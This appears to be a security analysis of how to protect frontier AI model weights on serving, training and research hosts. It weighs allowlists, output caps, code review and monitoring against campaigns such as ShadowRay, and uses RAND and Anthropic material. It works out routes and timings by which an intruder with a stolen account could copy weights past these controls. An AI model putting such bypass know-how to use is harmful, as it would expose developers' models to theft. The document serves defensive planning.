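Oligo described a second wave, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. This time the intruders used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread from one node to the rest of a cluster, and used captured clusters to look for new ones. They again installed miners, and limited the miners' processor use so that owners would be less likely to notice. Oligo said the intruders could also reach private models and source code. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the open internet, but this count does not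 show how many were attacked.

An allowlist on the nodes would have hurt these intruders more than it would have hurt Volt Typhoon. They wanted to make money from the graphics processors, and a strict list would have blocked their ready-made miners, which were compiled programs. But the list would not have kept them out, because Ray and Python were approved and the intruders' jobs were Python code. They could still have read every password and file available to the account that ran Ray. Keeping the job interface off the internet would have prevented both the mining and the credential theft.

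The presence of miners suggests that the attackers were criminals rather than a state. Still, ShadowRay is the only campaign described here that took place on the kind of host in the opening case, and the attackers used an approved Python system to get in, spread and find credentials.

### From these campaigns to a GPU node

None of these reports documents a state group stealing a frontier model's weights, and none describes intruders on a host with an enforced allowlist. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an allowlist hinders state intruders. The reported campaigns are also a biased sample, because investigators can describe only the intrusions they discover, and groups that leave few traces are less likely to be discovered.

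The evidence from Volt Typhoon also does not show how the group would have managed under an allowlist. The group chose built-in tools because they were quiet, and it could still bring a proxy client when it wanted one. An allowlist would have removed that option. Intruders who can do 95% of their work with preinstalled tools may still find the other 5% essential, and the reports do not identify which of its own programs the group could not have replaced.

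How much an intruder would lose on a GPU node depends on the task. If the stolen account can already read the model weights, the intruder loses almost nothing, because Python is enough to copy them. Keeping access for a long time without new programs is harder. Volt Typhoon stayed in some victims' networks for years, mainly by renewing stolen logins, but it could use administrators' accounts and Windows domain controllers. The lack of a compiled implant might be a much greater handicap on a cluster where logins require a physical security key.

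An allowlist could also matter earlier, if the stolen account cannot read the weights and the intruder has to obtain more privileges, often by exploiting a flaw in the operating system. Public programs for doing this are commonly compiled. A state group can usually rewrite one in Python or find another route, but that takes time and may require a test machine with the same software. A well-staffed group might lose a few days, though this is a guess because no source gives a figure.

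A laboratory could measure this loss by placing a dummy file the size of its model weights on two identical research nodes, enforcing an allowlist on only one, and giving professional testers the same stolen login for each. A different team would have to attack each node, because a team that had found a route on one would be faster on the other. The laboratory could then compare how long each team took to copy the file and how soon the defenders noticed. A second round could test the harder case, in which the login cannot read the file.

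## How the answer differs between serving, training and research hosts

How much an allowlist limits an intruder also depends on the host, mainly on how much unreviewed code the host has to run. A serving node answers users with one fixed program. A training node runs large jobs that colleagues have reviewed. On a research node, people write and change code all day.

RAND also treats training, research and deployment as separate environments. At SL3, an organization may keep a separate copy of the weights for each, so it can guard one copy much more strictly than another. However, a thief needs only one copy and will presumably target the least protected.

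### What each host needs

| | Serving node | Training node | Research node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters | Python, if the model server needs it | Python, a shell for job scripts and sometimes a compiler | Python, shells and whatever researchers install |
| Transfer tools | One program that fetches the model | A client for internal storage | A client for internal storage and usually a package installer |
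| Can it refuse typed commands? | Yes | Yes, except during repairs | No |
| Data that must leave the cluster | Answers to users, all day | Progress figures, and the finished model once | Charts, tables and sample answers |
| Regularity | Nearly the same every day | Regular until something fails | Changes with every project |

Serving hosts run the programs that are easiest to control, but they also have to send out the most data. A serving node that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out about 3.5 gigabytes of answers a day. If the administrator caps outbound data at twice that to leave room for busy hours, an intruder who controls the node can send out another 3.5 gigabytes a day. A terabyte of weights would take about 290 days to send, or about 18 if the intruder could first compress it by a factor of 16.

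A training node can work with a much lower limit. If engineers follow a run through 1,000 eight-byte measurements, a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let them receive a full set every 72 seconds, which is usually often enough. Checkpoints are far too large for this limit, so they have to stay inside the protected environment.

### One stolen account on three hosts

Suppose an intruder has a valid staff account without administrator privileges. On the serving node, the account's owner can send requests to the model and propose changes to its software. On the training node, the owner can submit reviewed jobs. On the research node, the owner can log in and load the weights. The table shows how each approach would affect an attempt to copy the weights, and the conditions the approach needs to work.

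| Approach | Serving node | Training node | Research node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter allowlist | Blocks, if the node has no shell and the account cannot change the software alone | Blocks outside programs, but Python remains | Blocks miners and compiled implants, but not copying |
| Approved scripts only | Blocks, if every interpreter on the node performs the check | Blocks, if reviewers approve the configuration as well as the code | Has little effect, because researchers have to type code |
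| Output limits | Slow the theft, if they cover all serving nodes together | Slow it to years, if checkpoints stay inside | Slow it to years, if the intruder cannot change the limit and it covers all accounts together |
| Monitoring | Reveals it, if somebody answers the alert in time | Reveals it, if the organization knows which jobs should read checkpoints | May reveal it, often too late |

A well-configured serving node has no command prompt for an intruder to log in to. The intruder's most likely route to the weights is therefore the release process, because a new version of the server could contain code that copies them. The allowlist and the script check would both let that version run, since the organization had approved it.

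A second reviewer protects against this. At SL3, RAND wants at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and staff must not be able to skip this step by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. At SL4, reviewers must wait at least 24 hours before approving a proposed change to the code that handles the weights. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight.

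RAND's SL3 also includes frequently comparing the software in use with a protected reference copy. A serving node should match its reference exactly, so any difference needs an explanation. A research node would fail the same comparison as soon as somebody installed a package.

The October update to Anthropic's safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of how regular serving traffic can be. The company now signs all its internal token traffic, and a prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. The signatures have caught one very rare and harmless fault. These checks are meant to detect tampering, so they would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, but staff can investigate every alarm from a check that raises so few.

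Even if the release process holds, the intruder can still use the model through the stolen account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a partial parallel from 2026. A few contractors at data-labeling companies got a key for Anthropic's models by exploiting a flaw, rather than through a stolen staff account, and used the models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, but nobody took any weights. A defender should expect the same outcome from a serving interface that works properly, because an outsider with a valid credential can use the model until somebody notices and then loses access.

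A training node falls between a serving host and a research host. Reviewing its code is practical because launches are rare. If a team starts three large runs a week and two colleagues each spend an hour reviewing each one, the reviews take six person-hours a week. The reviewers have to read each job's configuration as well as its script, since either can redirect the checkpoints.

When a training run fails, engineers may need a shell and a debugger on a node that has the weights in memory. If repairs take an hour a day, the node is much like a research node about 4% of the time. If an attacker with a stolen account could approve their own repair session, reviewing jobs would lose most of its benefit.

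Training is usually regular enough to monitor closely. A run that saves a checkpoint every three hours saves eight a day, so a ninth is worth investigating. So is any job that reads a checkpoint when no run is restarting. RAND's SL4 calls for this kind of monitoring, with an alert for any communication that doesn't match a small set of known behaviors. RAND concedes that an organization may be unable to apply it to everything it runs, and research nodes are an obvious example.

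On the research node, an intruder in the owner's account can load the weights and type code, so output limits provide most of the protection. The organization can also limit when the account has access. Under the approval procedure Anthropic introduced in 2025, permission to reach the weights expires automatically. A researcher who needed access for eight hours a week would have it for about 5% of the week. This would probably keep the weights from an intruder who had the account for one random hour, but not from one who kept it for a month. If an intruder used the account to request access, the second person would have to notice that the researcher hadn't made the request.

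Monitoring on a research node mostly shows what happened only afterward. In 2026, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring, which reviews past activity, to most internal use of its frontier AI agents. By January 2027, the company also aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. Such records could reveal strange account behavior within hours, but that helps only if an output limit has kept most of the weights from leaving by then. RAND also suggests decoy copies of the weights at SL3, but reports that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

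Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, recalls in a personal post that some people thought the company's 2025 security standard should stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing weights (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had. An intruder using such an employee's account has the same permissions, though usually less knowledge of the systems. This is a reason to keep the account's permissions narrow rather than rely on other controls to contain an account with broad permissions.

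### What the limits cost researchers

Many research tools are built for users who can read everything in the model, so popular debugging and interpretability software fails RAND's SL3 requirements. Interpretability researchers study how models produce their answers. They often record a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and then change some of them to see how the answer changes. An interface that only accepts and returns text cannot support this.

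Researchers can study a model's activations in an environment that caps outgoing data, but only if they do the analysis inside it. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token. The activations for one token take up two megabytes, and exporting them would take five hours under a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. A text of 1,000 tokens produces two gigabytes, twice the monthly quota that RAND suggests for an approved researcher. Researchers therefore have to bring plotting tools, notebooks and reference data into the environment and send out only the finished charts. This is workable, but somebody has to build and maintain a second working environment.

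Isolated networks are more disruptive because researchers on them cannot install packages from the internet, look up error messages or call outside services from the same machine. RAND's SL5 prioritizes security over availability so strongly that engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to run a very small imitation of the company's main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The plan was partly meant to measure how much productivity the company would lose under such security. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from that month to September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it skeptical that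 isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, though it had not concentrated on physical protection. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them. It has not published a figure for the lost productivity. The only systems it says it will soon move into isolated environments are for inference, which is what serving hosts do. Starting with inference makes sense because isolating an inference system disrupts far fewer people's work than isolating a research cluster.

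Not every control slows work this much. In 2025, Anthropic added reviews, required signatures on changes and named responsible teams for the code repositories that contained weights or security software. It reported that this did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. But the company gave no measurements to support this impression, which covers only selected repositories. Requiring a colleague to read every command on a research node would probably slow work more.

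Karnofsky thinks the wider effort had mixed results. He considers the limits on outgoing data a "pretty good bet", but worries that the attention to weights led the company to neglect many small improvements that would have protected everything else as well. A laboratory with a small security team might therefore stop more intrusions by removing old accounts and installing updates on time before it builds an elaborate environment for weights.

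### How many people need access

RAND's experts were split over whether to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens. RAND does not say who held which view. The 32 people it interviewed included 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, so the split may not have been between companies and outsiders.

Arithmetic supports those who want few accounts. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder gets at least one is then about 18% with 20 accounts and 63% with 100. The true rate per account could be much lower where every login needs a physical key, but adding accounts would still raise the overall risk.

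The other side can fairly object that the calculation treats every account as equally dangerous, when an account that can use only a capped environment exposes far less than one that can make full copies of the weights. RAND's own limits reflect this difference by allowing five times as many people to use the capped environment as to copy the weights. RAND also says that narrower interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. Once those interfaces exist, the number of people with each kind of access matters more than the total number authorized.

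Restricting access to a small group also makes it harder to keep someone on call for failures. Suppose 20 people may handle the weights, and a training run needs someone available at all hours for each of four specialties, such as storage or networking. With five people per specialty, everyone is on call one week in five, and one resignation makes it one week in four for the rest of that specialty. The organization will be tempted to grant emergency access to people outside the group, and such exceptions are easy to forget.

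Karnofsky thinks protection against states would require far greater sacrifices than this. He sees no plausible way to secure a leading company's weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing AI development or restricting work so much that the effect would be similar. He opposes Anthropic slowing down in this way alone. The RAND report also projects that some SL5 measures would take years, but it describes what that level of security would require and does not say that every company should aim for it.

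### Whether research nodes should hold full frontier weights

The case against keeping a frontier model's full weights on ordinary research nodes is that these hosts have the weakest protection. Spending heavily to secure serving and training nodes does little to protect a model that hundreds of researchers can open in a notebook. RAND already rules out such direct access at SL3 and above.

Much research also doesn't need the largest model. A researcher can write and test a new analysis tool on a small model whose theft would matter little. RAND leaves research on smaller models out of its research environment. Other projects need only the large model's answers, which a serving node can provide.

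Researchers who want the full weights can reply that a behavior that appears only in the most capable model cannot be studied in a smaller one, and that its cause may lie in the middle layers, which a serving interface hides. Rewriting the available tools for a narrower interface takes time, and researchers often cannot know in advance which numbers they will want to see. If the interface is too narrow, they may spend more time asking for new functions than doing research.

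Heavy restrictions can also weaken security. Karnofsky warns that staff who find a safety requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. On a research cluster, someone who has to wait a week for access has a strong reason to keep an unofficial copy after the permission ends. The organization would then have the extra copy it was trying to prevent, on an unmonitored host.

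The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because researchers in RAND's capped environment can work with the full weights and lack only a fast connection to systems outside it. A laboratory could therefore keep the full model off its ordinary research nodes and put it on a few capped hosts for projects that need its internals. Most researchers would keep their current tools and work on smaller models or through the serving interface, while a few would accept slower output in exchange for full access.

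This arrangement seems better than giving every research node the weights, as long as few projects need the capped hosts. If half of them do, projects will have to wait for those hosts, and managers will come under pressure to loosen the cap. A laboratory can estimate the demand before it changes anything. Its job records should show how many research jobs loaded the full model last month, and the researchers can say how many of those could have used a smaller model or sent requests to a serving node instead.
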